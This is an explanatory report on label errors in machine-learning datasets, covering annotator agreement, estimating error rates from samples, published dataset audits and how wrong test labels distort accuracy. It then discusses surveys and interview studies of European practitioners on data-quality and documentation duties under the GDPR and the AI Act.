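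Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Assume that each of the 1,000 CVs has exactly one correct label. On the 100 CVs where the annotators differ, one of them must be wrong, which makes 100 errors among 2,000 labels, or 5%. The average error rate could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if both annotators are right on the other 900 CVs, to 95%, if both are wrong on all of them.

High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. They can easily make the same mistake because they read the same guideline, have similar backgrounds or answer the same badly designed question. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which two readers sorted errors in EU legal texts into serious and not serious. They agreed 95.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92, but both readers were the same AI model. Their agreement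 shows that the model is consistent, which it would also be if it misunderstood what "serious" meant.

The design of the task can have the same effect on people. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is one of the most widely used datasets in computer vision. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the dataset's original annotators saw a photograph with one proposed label and only had to say whether it was valid. Their instructions told them to ignore other objects. If a photograph showed a desk with a mouse on it, every annotator could truthfully confirm "desk", and the dataset would record nothing about the mouse. More annotators would not have helped. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't remove biases that annotators share.

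### How to estimate the error rate from a sample

To find out how many labels are wrong, somebody has to compare them with a more reliable answer. For the nursing applications, that might be the joint decision of two senior recruiters who have the full file and a written guideline. They can't review every label, so they check 400 chosen at random and find 12 errors, or 3%.

Another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. With the observed rate *p*, the sample size *n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

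[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. The company can therefore report that its error rate is probably below 5.2%, but it cannot claim that the rate is below 4%. If it checked four times as many labels (1,600) and again found 3% wrong, the interval would only narrow to about 2.3% to 4.0%.

Reporting only the overall error rate of 3% can also hide a much higher rate in one class. Suppose that 60 of the 400 labels are "suitable" and that 10 of the 12 errors are among them. The error rate is then 17% for "suitable" (10 out of 60) and 0.6% for "unsuitable" (2 out of 340). With only 60 labels, though, the interval for "suitable" is wide, from about 9% to 28%. It would be better to draw 200 labels from each class and weight the two results by class size to get the overall rate.

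The rarer error may be more serious for applicants, because it means a suitable person was labeled "unsuitable". The interval for two errors in 340 runs from about 0.2% to 2.1%. If 8,500 of the company's 10,000 labels are "unsuitable", between about 14 and 180 of them may be wrong in this way.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the senior recruiters. A sample may also give them too little experience to notice some errors. In 2023 Larson and colleagues estimated from a sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP pages that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting pages that fitted several categories. Larson and Leach reviewed all the pages from the same part of the dataset and found an error rate of 8.97%. The difference between the two rates is larger than sampling error would explain. They suspect that people who review a whole category see more of its borderline cases.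 They also found patterns that nobody had noticed in the sample, such as press releases scattered across two categories.

Checking only suspicious labels, such as those a model disagrees with, is an efficient way to find errors but a bad way to estimate their rate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and looked at the 1,892 for which every classifier disagreed with the label. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all the photographs. An auditor who checked only this group would greatly overestimate the error rate, and would find only about a fifth of the wrong labels.

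### How many labels are wrong in well-known datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. They trained a model on each dataset and used software to flag labels to which the model gave a low probability. They then showed each flagged item, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five paid online workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it.

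That figure is a minimum, because nobody looked at labels the software hadn't flagged. More thorough audits have since found higher rates:

| Dataset | Content | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Audits from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | 0.8% (Guo) |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% | – |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% | – |
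| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% | About 12% (Volkov and colleagues); 11.1% or 15.7% (Guo) |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% | – |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned documents | – | 10.5% (Larson and Leach) |

The estimated rate of label errors in ImageNet roughly doubled once people checked every photograph in the validation set. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who relabeled all 50,000. About 8% showed an object from a different class than the one on the label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third showed objects from several classes, so even a correct label was incomplete.

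The relabeling team expected to write its guidelines in advance but couldn't. At first, annotators had to mark every visible object, so the results depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. It also had to decide whether to count a toy gun as a gun and a face in a mirror as a face.

Guo gives two error rates for ImageNet because two independent relabelings produced different results. Excluding unclear cases, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the relabeling by Volkov's team. The figure is 15.7% according to an earlier relabeling from 2020, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the photographs, but chance alone would produce about 77% agreement because most labels are right in both. Kappa,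 which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.4, so the two relabelings disagree about many of the errors.

Corrections were also uncertain in the older study. Northcutt and colleagues counted 2,916 ImageNet labels as wrong, but a majority of the five workers accepted the software's suggested replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, a majority saw both classes or neither, or there was no majority. The researchers also noticed that a correction was occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on it.

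Under any reading of the error clause, a provider would have a weak argument if it cited these figures to show that a 3% error rate is better than normal. The figures come from research datasets, most of them images, that nobody built for a high-risk system. Volkov and colleagues attribute ImageNet's problems largely to minimally trained crowd workers, and RVL-CDIP had no written definitions. A company that trains its annotators and writes a guideline should be able to do better. The error rates also range from 0.15% for digits to about 10% for sketches, which suggests that no single threshold would make sense for all kinds of labels.

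### How wrong test labels distort reported accuracy

A good test can reveal whether errors in the training labels have made a model worse, but errors in the test labels make the test less reliable.

Suppose the nursing-software company compares two models on 1,000 test applications, 30 of which have the wrong label. Both models are right on 921 of the 970 correctly labeled applications. On the other 30, model A is right 28 times, while model B has learned the annotators' habits and reproduces all 30 errors.

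| | Matches the test labels | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 923 (92.3%) | 949 (94.9%) |
| Model B | 951 (95.1%) | 921 (92.1%) |

The company would choose model B and report an accuracy of 95.1%, although model A is better. If the 30 errors had been random, neither model could have learned to reproduce them, and both scores would have been a little too low. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they usually appear in the training labels too.

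Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in real models. On the mislabeled test images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of the models, but if the share of mislabeled images in the ImageNet test set had been 6% higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

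In the newer ImageNet audit, Volkov and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet's own labels with general-purpose models that were not. Scoring against the corrected labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain arises because any object in the picture now counts as a correct answer. But on single-class photographs whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 found the right class 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was far better on the rest.

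The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, by a model called LayoutLLM. If the test pages have the same error rates as the whole collection, 3.8% of them are labeled with one category when another is correct. A model that always chose the correct category would then score at most about 96.2%, so LayoutLLM would have had to reproduce at least two thirds of those wrong labels to reach 98.8%.

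It could do so because the errors follow patterns. Of the "letter" pages that Larson and Leach relabeled, 84% became "memo", and the same confusion appears in both the training and test pages. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The auditors corrected the labels, fixed the duplicates and other defects, and retrained 13 models. The most accurate model then reached 96.5%.

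A company that can't afford to relabel everything should probably begin with the test set. Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting at least those labels, which for the nursing software means reviewing 1,000 applications instead of 10,000.

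## What did the survey of 185 European data practitioners find?

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people who work on machine-learning systems in the EU. Two thirds said they fill in missing values, and half said they check data for accuracy. About four in ten had problems with missing values, and about as many had problems with poor documentation. The paper covers the data work around labeling but reports no results on labels.

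### Who answered, and what the researchers asked

The researchers recruited people from November 2024 by snowball sampling, asking their contacts to pass the survey on to colleagues. They wrote to people at more than 50 organisations and posted the link on LinkedIn, Discord and Slack. Of the 250 people who started the survey, 185 finished it and remained in the analysis after the researchers removed suspected bots and people who had answered too quickly. Respondents came from 24 EU countries, and 29.5% of them worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

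A sample like this can't show how common a practice is among all European practitioners. People who know a data-quality researcher, or who spend time in a machine-learning group on Slack, may take more care over data than others. Wang and colleagues also warn that the results may reflect conditions in large companies more than in small ones.

Respondents could choose several answers to most questions. The questions about daily practice didn't mention legal obligations, because people may be less honest if a question implies that they are breaking the law. An engineer could therefore report a lack of documentation without admitting to a breach. This probably made the answers more candid, but it also means that respondents didn't say whether their companies complied with the law.

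In November 2024 the AI Act had been in force for three months, while the GDPR had applied for more than six years. The answers therefore describe what practitioners did three years before anyone has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. The researchers also asked whether respondents' teams build high-risk systems, but the main percentages cover all respondents, including those whose systems Article 10 will never affect.

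### Nine dimensions of data quality

Before writing the questions, Wang and colleagues chose nine dimensions of data quality from the engineering literature and matched them to provisions of the GDPR and the AI Act. They used the dimensions to write the answer options. Leaving out the recitals, the mapping looks like this:

| Dimension | Meaning | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data are correct and reliable | Articles 5(1)(d), 16 | Article 10(3) |
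| Traceability | People can follow changes to the data | Articles 30, 32 | Articles 12, 19 |
| Relevancy | The data suit the task | Article 5(1)(c) | Articles 10(2)(e), 10(3) |
| Timeliness | The data are up to date and available when needed | Article 5(1)(d) | – |
| Completeness | Nothing necessary is missing | Article 5(1)(c) | Article 10(3) |
| Documentation | Clear information describes the data and their management | Articles 5(2), 30, 35 | Articles 11, 12, 13, 18; Annexes IV, XI |
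| Accessibility | Authorised users can get and use the data | Articles 15, 20 | – |
| Security | Outsiders can't see or misuse personal data | Articles 5(1)(f), 25, 32 | Article 2(7) |
| Bias mitigation | The data treat groups fairly | Article 22(4) | Articles 10(2)(f) and (g), 10(3), 10(5) |

The last row is out of date because the 2026 amendments moved the exception for sensitive data to Article 4a. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, this exception should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare to comply. Article 2(7), in the security row, still leaves the GDPR unaffected, but now names Article 4a as an exception. The documentation row is still correct, although small mid-caps may now use the simplified form previously reserved for smaller firms.

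The mapping also has weaknesses unrelated to the amendments. It links traceability to Article 12, whose logs don't cover changes to training labels. Article 10(2)(b), on the origin of data, would be a closer match, but the mapping omits it. The mapping also omits Article 10(2)(d), on what the data are supposed to measure, and Article 10(2)(c), the point that names annotation and labeling. Article 10(2)(c) also names updating, so it could have filled the empty cell for timeliness.

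Wang and colleagues did not treat consistency as a separate dimension because it correlates closely with accuracy. That may be reasonable for a column of dates, but it is less reasonable for labels, since two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

The mapping is more useful where engineers and lawyers use the same word differently. To an engineer, a complete dataset usually has no empty cells. Under the AI Act, it must also cover the people the provider will use the system on. The GDPR allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs. The nursing-software company could fill every cell in its table and still have no applications from rural clinics. It could also hold more details about each applicant than the GDPR permits. The same team used a similar mapping to plan the interviews in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026).

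### Practices, problems and motives

Most respondents chose between three and five data-quality practices. These are the main results:

| | Answer | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Filling missing values | 66% | 59–72% |
| Practice | Aligning data with project goals | 54% | 47–61% |
| Practice | Verifying accuracy and reliability | 50% | 43–57% |
| Problem | Missing critical values | 43% | 36–50% |
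| Problem | Lack of documentation | 41% | 34–48% |
| Problem | Data privacy | 37% | 30–44% |
| Problem | Incorrect values | 33% | 27–40% |
| Problem | Data bias | 30% | 24–37% |
| Motive | Effect on model performance | 68% | 61–74% |

Respondents most often chose missing values (80 people) and lack of documentation (76) as problems. The order of these two means little because they differ by only four people. The gap between missing values and bias (56) is harder to attribute to chance.

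These are Wilson intervals, which assume that respondents are independent random draws, but colleagues who forward a survey to each other are not independent. Suppose the respondents came in groups of four colleagues whose answers had a correlation of 0.2. The sample would then be equivalent to 185 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 116 independent people, and the interval for the share reporting missing values as a problem would widen to about 35–52%. Selection is a bigger concern, since no interval can account for the kinds of people the survey didn't reach.

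The practices would improve labels less than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues describe verification as including checks on numerical ranges and formats. Such checks would catch an applicant listed with 230 years of experience, but they would miss an applicant wrongly labeled "suitable", because "suitable" is a permitted value. Respondents also said that checking for every error takes a lot of resources, and many teams check only part of their data.

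Practitioners often fill gaps by estimating the missing value or collecting more data. If the nursing-software company used a model to estimate its 600 missing hiring decisions, the estimates would be pseudo-labels. Its dataset would look more complete, but the company would have to explain in its technical documentation that no recruiter had made those decisions.

Most of this work happens between data collection and training, when teams usually label data. Wang and colleagues counted 380 mentions of data-quality activities at the processing stage, including 114 of completeness and 69 of privacy. Fairness was a minority concern at all three stages, with 23 mentions for data collection, 34 for processing and 30 for model evaluation.

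Model performance, the most common motive, will lead teams to fix errors that lower a model's score but gives them little reason to fix systematic label errors, which can raise the score.

### Tools in use and tools wanted

About 22% of respondents used scripts or other tools that they or their colleagues had written. They liked having full control and being able to adapt them to their own products. Among ready-made tools, Azure Data Factory (Microsoft's service for moving and transforming data) and TensorFlow Data Validation (Google's open-source data checker) were the most common. Larger companies tended to use a wider range of tools.

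Custom scripts matter for the Act because they can contain labeling decisions. For example, a line of code that changes "reserve list" to "unsuitable" is a labeling rule, even if the programmer thought of it as data cleaning. Only 12.3% of the people who relied on custom tools asked for comprehensive documentation features. If the 22% who relied on custom tools is a share of all 185 respondents, that 12.3% is about five people, too few to support a general conclusion.

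Respondents chose an average of three features they would like tools to have. They most often chose automated data validation (69 people) and support for regulatory compliance (68), followed by privacy protection (58), bias detection (51) and security (45). Demand for compliance support was high even before the AI Act's data duties applied. Automated validation would help with labels only if the tool had something to compare them with, such as a second annotator's answer or a model's prediction.

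### Do practitioners learn the rules from legal teams?

Respondents who worked with legal teams said they were familiar with 3.81 regulatory aspects on average, compared with 1.94 for those who didn't. The survey did not test their knowledge. The aspects concern the processing of personal data, such as managing consent and keeping data confidential, so the figures do not measure knowledge of the AI Act.

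The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001) on a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether members of one group tend to have higher values than members of the other. The researchers estimated the difference at 2 aspects (95% interval 1 to 3), the median across all possible pairs of one person from each group. Respondents who worked with legal teams also felt responsible for more aspects, 2.40 on average against 1.26.

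Some engineers probably learn the rules from lawyers, but companies may also choose engineers who already know the rules to work with the legal team. The type of company could also explain the gap. Average engagement ranged from 4.5 aspects in healthcare to 1.8 in manufacturing, with the public sector and justice (4.4), recruitment (4.1), technology (2.4) and retail (2.1) in between. It was also higher in larger companies, which are more likely to have lawyers on hand.

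A simple example shows how much sector alone could explain. Suppose that everyone in healthcare knows 4.5 aspects and everyone in manufacturing knows 1.8, whether or not they ever meet a lawyer. If 75% of the people who work with legal teams are in healthcare, but only 10% of the others are, the averages are

0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 1.8 ≈ 3.8 and 0.10 × 4.5 + 0.90 × 1.8 ≈ 2.1.

This nearly reproduces the reported gap, even though nobody learned anything from lawyers. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare similar people in similar companies, or measure what the same people know before and after they start working with lawyers.

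Wang and colleagues recommend that legal and technical staff review data together at key stages. The survey can't prove that this works, but the advice is sensible because somebody has to connect the legal requirements with the data. A lawyer who knows that point (d) requires an account of what the data measure may need an engineer to explain that the label "suitable" means a recruiter once wanted to interview the applicant.

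### Why bias work and bias problems go together

Respondents who worked on the fair representation of groups were much more likely to report data bias as a problem. The correlation, *r*, was about 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.67. On this scale 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For two yes-or-no answers, a correlation of 0.58 would arise if, for example, 59 of the 185 respondents worked on fair representation and the answers split like this:

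| | Reports bias | Doesn't report bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on fair representation | 41 | 18 | 59 |
| Doesn't work on it | 15 | 111 | 126 |
| Total | 56 | 129 | 185 |

In this illustration, 69% of the people who work on fairness report bias, compared with 12% of the rest. This difference is very unlikely to mean that fairness work makes data more biased.

Wang and colleagues suggest that teams using current techniques still have the problem because those techniques are often insufficient. That may be true, but the same correlation would appear even if the techniques worked well, because teams that discover bias have a reason to start working on it, and teams that look for it are more likely to find it. The nursing-software company, for instance, would not know that recruiters marked down applicants with career gaps until it compared the rates. The kind of product also matters,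 since a team whose product screens job applicants has more reason to work on fairness and to worry about bias than a team whose product inspects screws.

The yes-or-no format also doesn't record improvement. A company that had reduced a difference between groups from 13 percentage points to 2 might still list bias as a problem. And some people tick more boxes than others, which makes many pairs of answers correlate. Using privacy-enhancing technologies similarly correlates with reporting privacy problems, at 0.53 (0.42 to 0.63).

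Fair-representation work also correlated with wanting to reduce the risk of non-compliance (0.43, interval 0.30 to 0.54) and, more weakly, with wanting a better product (0.21, interval 0.07 to 0.34). Legal rules may therefore be encouraging some of this work, although people in regulated sectors would probably report both the work and the compliance motive anyway.

### How little the survey can tell about labels

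None of the nine dimensions is about labeling, nor are any of the practices or problems that Wang and colleagues report on. People who label data appear only in the background discussion and the list of roles. The full questionnaire, which is in a supplement, may ask about labels, but the paper doesn't report any answers about them.

The share of teams with label errors could be higher or lower than the 33% of respondents (61 people) who reported "incorrect values". A label is a value, so some of them may have meant wrong labels, but others may have meant mistyped ages or faulty sensor readings. A team could also have thousands of wrong labels and not know it, especially if it only checks ranges and formats.

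The figure for lack of documentation has the same limitation. A respondent who chose this answer may have inherited a dataset without a labeling guideline, which would make it hard to describe the labeling procedures as Annex IV requires. The missing document could equally have been an explanation of a column called "status_2".

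## What do practitioners say in interviews about meeting EU data rules?

Practitioners interviewed about EU data rules mostly accept them and say they check their data, but they find it harder to prove afterwards what they did. The most detailed account is *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, for which researchers at the University of Amsterdam interviewed 14 people between April and December 2025. Many of the 14 said they would struggle to give a regulator full documentation of their training data. The paper reports almost nothing specifically about labels, so applying its findings to them requires some inference.

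### Who took part in the 14 interviews

The same team also ran the survey of 185 practitioners, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, conferences and meet-ups. They looked for people who worked with personal data or on high-risk systems, so some participants may never have to comply with Article 10. For example, one builds sales forecasts for a retailer, and such a system is unlikely to be high-risk.

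Five of the 14 interviewees worked at least partly in finance, and 12 worked for organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Ten had data or engineering jobs. The other four were legal and compliance staff in the audit industry, all from organisations in the same size band, so they could be colleagues.

The study counted "data collectors and labellers" as practitioners, but its participant table lists no dedicated annotator. The closest is R10, a data scientist who also collects data for property price forecasts. Other participants predict fraud or disease. Labels for such work often come from existing records, such as sale prices, confirmed fraud cases and diagnoses. These participants may therefore have experience of receiving labels from someone else, but the study has no account from anyone whose main job is deciding what a label should be.

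Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers asked about the participant's work, then about a real data-quality problem that a compliance risk had brought to light. Next, they read out three vignettes (short hypothetical scenarios) and asked how the participant's team would "realistically" respond. People with more compliance experience also answered questions about working with legal teams.

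Admitting to poor data practices can be risky for an employee, so the researchers took some care to get candid answers. They spoke informally with most participants beforehand, promised anonymity, and explained that they were not assessing anyone's compliance or looking for perfect answers. They sorted the transcripts by data-quality dimension and legal requirement, and also looked for themes they had not expected. They stopped recruiting once the recurring themes stopped changing.

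### A biased model, an undocumented dataset and an audit

In the first vignette, a company has already released a model that performs well overall but significantly worse for one group, such as older users. Participants said that retraining alone would not solve this. They would need to collect more data, redesign the model's inputs or build a special evaluation, all of which are hard to justify when a deadline is close. "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live," said R1, who works at a bank. Some also said that a fix can lower accuracy for everyone else, and that they rarely had a clear criterion for when a fix was good enough.

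The Act doesn't supply that criterion either. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate" measures against the biases a provider identifies, but doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. An engineer negotiating with management over a delay therefore has no legal threshold to cite.

None of the remedies in the paper involves checking the labels of the affected group, which would often be a cheap first step. Suppose the nursing software is right about 94% of applicants under 50 and 94% of those over 50. In the test data, 1% of the younger applicants' labels and 10% of the older applicants' labels are wrong at random. With two possible labels, the measured accuracy is

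*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*,

where *t* is the true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels. This gives 93% for the younger group and 85% for the older one. The company would see a gap of 8 percentage points and might spend months collecting data to repair a model that works equally well for both groups. Systematic errors, which a model can learn to reproduce, could instead hide a real gap.

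In the second vignette, a dataset from another company could make a model more accurate, but its documentation is incomplete. Nobody knows how or why the other company collected the data, and management wants to use it quickly. Several participants said they would block the dataset until someone had established how the data were collected and whether there was a legal basis for using them. Others admitted that the pressure to deliver sometimes overrides these concerns. R4 said they might run an experiment "just to see if it helps", knowing that this would create a compliance problem later. R3, a data engineer, described a dataset from a source the team can't trust as a "time bomb".

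The AI Act's data duties concern systems that reach the market, but the GDPR applies even to an experiment of this kind if the data are personal. If the experiment shows that the dataset raises accuracy by two points, the team also has a strong reason to keep it, and the missing information about its origin is no easier to find.

Suppliers can also provide false information, which may be worse than incomplete documentation. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, four of whom raised concerns about data vendors faking consent. Vendors may claim to have collected data that they got elsewhere. They may also mix records of people who consented with records of people who didn't, and the buyer has no way to check.

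In the third vignette, a regulator asks the company to show that its training data meet the legal requirements, with evidence of accuracy checks and bias assessments and documentation of how it handled the data. Participants said they could provide some of this, such as accuracy checks, examples of bias tests and a basic record of where the data came from. Many said they could not produce a continuous account from data collection to the released model, and R3 could show only "what we tested last month".

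This is a serious weakness because the Act requires the technical documentation to exist before the system goes on the market. A provider that starts assembling it only when a regulator asks for it is too late. The missing part would probably include how the data was labeled, since labeling usually takes place long before the tests that R3's team could show.

### Why the records are hard to put together

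Participants blamed much of the difficulty on the number of teams and systems that data pass through before reaching a model. R7, who predicts diseases, said the teams that bring data into the company often don't know what matters for the model. The teams that build the model don't know what happened to the data earlier. R9, a data science manager, said that "by the time it reaches us, no one really knows who validated what". R2, who validates models at a bank, joked that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools.

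Labels taken from business records are especially vulnerable to this. If one team at the nursing-software company converts "reserve list" into "unsuitable" and another trains the model, the second team could keep complete records of its own work that don't mention the conversion.

The written documentation has the same problem. Participants said that descriptions of the same data are spread across Git (a system that tracks changes to code), notebooks (files that combine code with its results) and internal wikis, and that nothing keeps them consistent. R10 said that teams discover during audits that "everyone's documentation tells a slightly different story". If two people labeled every application according to the wiki, but only a tenth according to the notebook, an auditor can't tell which is right, and the people who could have explained the difference may have left.

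McCormack and colleagues found much the same with different participants. Eleven of their 15 interviewees mentioned that it was hard to keep documentation up to date. People lost time emailing and phoning colleagues to ask what a data field meant, and sometimes walked over to the people who had collected the data. Some companies had rushed to build models that didn't work because the builders had made false assumptions about the training data. One lead data scientist's partial remedy was to set quality thresholds for incoming data, which flagged mistakes at their source sooner than the model's performance figures did.

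The Amsterdam participants also complained about their tools. Software for managing versions of data and models can record what changed but not why. Adding one input from a new source, or training on a longer period of data, can change a team's legal basis for using the data or how long it may keep the data, but the tool records an ordinary technical update. The same would be true of labels. A version history might show that 3,000 labels changed in March, but not that the team had rewritten its guideline to count care-home work as nursing experience.

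For bias, teams commonly relied on ad hoc scripts. No organisation reported having a single system for bias evaluation that would satisfy Article 10. The Act doesn't require one, and a simple script can be a good way to compare how often recruiters marked two groups "suitable". But if the script was on the laptop of someone who has left, nobody may be able to repeat the calculation. McCormack and colleagues reported that bias testing was typically informal and started with an individual's interest in the subject. A senior data analyst told them that even when staff found bias, management could decide against reducing it. The analysts presented several options, and senior leaders chose mainly by expected profit.

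Teams rarely write documentation while they do the work, so someone has to reconstruct it later. R2 spent weeks every year translating the bank's technical work into plain language for a 200-page compliance report. When R2's team had to justify a model's inputs, it often pieced the reasons together by hand, which R2 called "detective work we shouldn't have to do". R3's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong".

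The 200-page report shows how much work documentation can take, but it is weak evidence about the AI Act. Nobody had to comply with the Act's high-risk duties in 2025, so R2 was probably writing it mainly to meet other rules, such as banking rules. A bank that already produces such a report may find Annex IV fairly easy to meet, while a start-up without one would have to start from scratch, although its report could be much shorter.

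R5 and R6 said that AI assistants could summarise code or descriptions of data but could not keep documentation up to date as a system changed. This may no longer be true, because coding agents have improved a great deal since the interviews. But an agent can only work from what somebody recorded. If no one wrote down in 2025 why the annotators stopped using a third class, an agent can't recover the reason in 2028.

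The GDPR also lets people require a company to erase their data in certain cases. Participants said they could remove a record from the main table but not reliably from the files and calculations derived from it. R5 asked how to remove someone from the historical data used to train a model, given that retraining can be too expensive. If a nurse asks the software company to delete an application, the company would have to find every copy, including those it sent to annotators and the second opinions it collected to measure agreement.

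### Who is responsible?

Technical and legal staff often each thought the other was in charge. R6, who analyses personnel data at a transport company, said the data team had expected the legal department to review its procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it." Both groups told the researchers they wanted to be involved earlier. When legal staff came in just before a release, engineers had little time to change the model's inputs or write the missing documentation.

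Some companies depended on a few employees who understood both sides and translated between them, on top of a heavy workload. Others treated compliance as a one-time task. According to R11, one of the four compliance specialists, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" after lawyers had signed off the first version, until the next big review. The Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation up to date, so a team that changes its labeling guideline after the legal review must also update the description in that documentation.

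Ten of the 15 people in the Irish and British study also asked for clearer lines of responsibility. In some of their organisations, each department thought that another should keep the compliance documents. In a poster about a Swedish-led study of a network-video company, Wagner and colleagues report that mostly the legal department was dealing with the AI Act at the time. Lawyers are unlikely to know labeling details such as whether two annotators labeled the same image.

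Article 17 should make this harder to ignore, since it requires a framework that sets out who is responsible for what, but companies could still comply only on paper. Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that some bonuses depended on obtaining certificates, which gave staff a financial reason to assess their own systems favourably. They also said that outside auditors sometimes discussed problems with a company before writing anything in an official report. These accounts suggest that a file can look complete because someone was paid to make it look that way, but the interviewees' example was ISO 27001, an information security standard, so their experience may not carry over to assessments under the AI Act.

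### What support do they want?

Participants in the Amsterdam interviews wanted tools that, in R1's words, "tell us the compliance story, not just the technical one". They wanted these tools to record where data came from, why the company is allowed to use them, and how long it may keep them. They also wanted the tools to update the documentation when the data changed and warn the team when a new dataset or model version needed legal review. Participants also asked for repeatable bias tests and a way to delete a person's data from every stage at once.

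Interviewees also wanted companies to assign each task to a named role, review data regularly, and give staff templates or checklists with simple explanations of what regulators expect. Several said that data-quality work was invisible and unrewarded, and that managers should include it in project schedules. Scheduling this time may matter more than the tools, because a template for describing labeling procedures is of little use to an engineer who has no time to fill it in.

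For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven experts in Germany. One described a flowchart for deciding whether the Act affected a process, and another had estimated the risk category of products early on. Several saw the structures that companies had built for the GDPR as a good foundation. That is true for privacy, but a GDPR team has normally had no reason to check whether an annotator's judgment was right. One interviewee said the company would need a specialised law firm, but that such firms were expensive and had long waiting lists.

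### How do the other interview studies compare?

Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese (2024) interviewed 21 companies for *Voices from the Frontline*, the oldest of these studies. They presented it at a conference in early January 2024, two months before the European Parliament passed the Act, so the companies were commenting on a draft. The companies viewed the draft positively overall but wanted more detailed rules and more input from AI experts. According to Lawo and colleagues' summary, they found documentation burdensome and needed help assessing performance and bias.

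Lawo's team interviewed seven people, all men, in July and August 2024, just as the final Act was entering into force, so they were describing problems they expected to have. Only one had an engineering job. They worried that historical data would make models discriminate and that privacy law would make it hard to get good data. One thought documentation duties would be "just horror for the big companies".

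One interviewee gave the example of a recruitment system that learns from ten years of records in which most managers are older white men. He wanted a representative dataset, but adding more women to the data would not remove past decision-makers' preferences from the labels.

McCormack and colleagues don't date their interviews, so it isn't clear which version of the law their participants had in mind. Their sample included people from IT security, data analytics, marketing and customer support, but no machine-learning engineers. The researchers asked about general principles of trustworthy AI rather than the duties in the Act. All 15 participants mentioned problems with the accuracy or trustworthiness of data, and eight mentioned inconsistent data entry.

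Wagner, Gupta and colleagues (2024) report partly different findings in *AI Act high-risk requirements readiness*. They interviewed six people at the network-video company and three outside experts, and concluded that the company already had well-established practices for record-keeping and technical documentation. Its open problems were mainly in data quality and governance.

| Study | When | Who took part | Stage of the law | Main findings about data |
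|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | By January 2024 | 21 companies | Draft | Documentation a burden; help needed with bias |
| Lawo and colleagues | July–August 2024 | 7 experts in Germany | Final text, entering into force | Historical bias; conflict between privacy and data quality |
| Wagner and colleagues | Published in late 2024 | 6 people at one company, 3 outside experts | Interview dates not given | Documentation well established; data governance an open problem |
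| McCormack and colleagues | Published in 2025 | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK | Interview dates not given | Inaccurate data; outdated documentation; informal bias tests |
| *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* | April–December 2025 | 14 practitioners in the EU | In force, but high-risk duties not yet applicable | Scattered records; documentation written afterwards; unclear duties |

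The studies differ most on documentation. Lawo and colleagues point out that most start-ups in a 2022 survey by Liebl and Klein considered record-keeping and technical documentation manageable. But participants in Lawo and colleagues' study and in Koh's saw them as costly extra work. The network-video company was confident about both.

Who was interviewed may be part of the explanation. The interviewees in the network-video study were middle and upper management, according to its poster, and managers may know that a documentation process exists without knowing how well it works. The Amsterdam researchers mostly spoke to the people who have to write the documents. The subject also matters, because "record-keeping" in the Act means the logs of a running system, which a maker of security cameras could easily have in good order. A company can also document a product well but the data behind it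 badly, which would fit this company's difficulties with data governance.

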